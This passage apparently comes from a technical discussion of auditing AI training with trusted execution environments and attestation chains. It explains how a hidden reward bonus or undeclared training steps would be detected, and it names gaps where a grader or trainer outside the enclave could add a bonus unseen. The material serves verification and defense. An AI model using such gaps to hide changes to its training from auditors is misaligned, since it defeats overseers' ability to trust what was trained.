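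If the *hidden term* is in the measured reward code but not in the disclosed code, the two have different measurements. The auditor doesn't need 3,000 random episodes to find this, because the code for the bonus changes the measurement even if the bonus never applies. If a separate grading service adds the bonus, that service needs its own TEE and attestation, because the measured reward code only receives a preference score that already includes the bonus. A trainer outside the TEE could also add the bonus after receiving a signed reward, and the auditor would have to find it by re-executing updates.

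For the *undeclared steps*, the chain of attestations ends at the last recorded checkpoint, and the released model has a different hash. Users can detect the mismatch themselves if the developer serves the model from a TEE and gives them the attestation. If the developer serves it from ordinary machines, the training attestations remain valid, but users can't tell whether they are using the model that the attestations describe.
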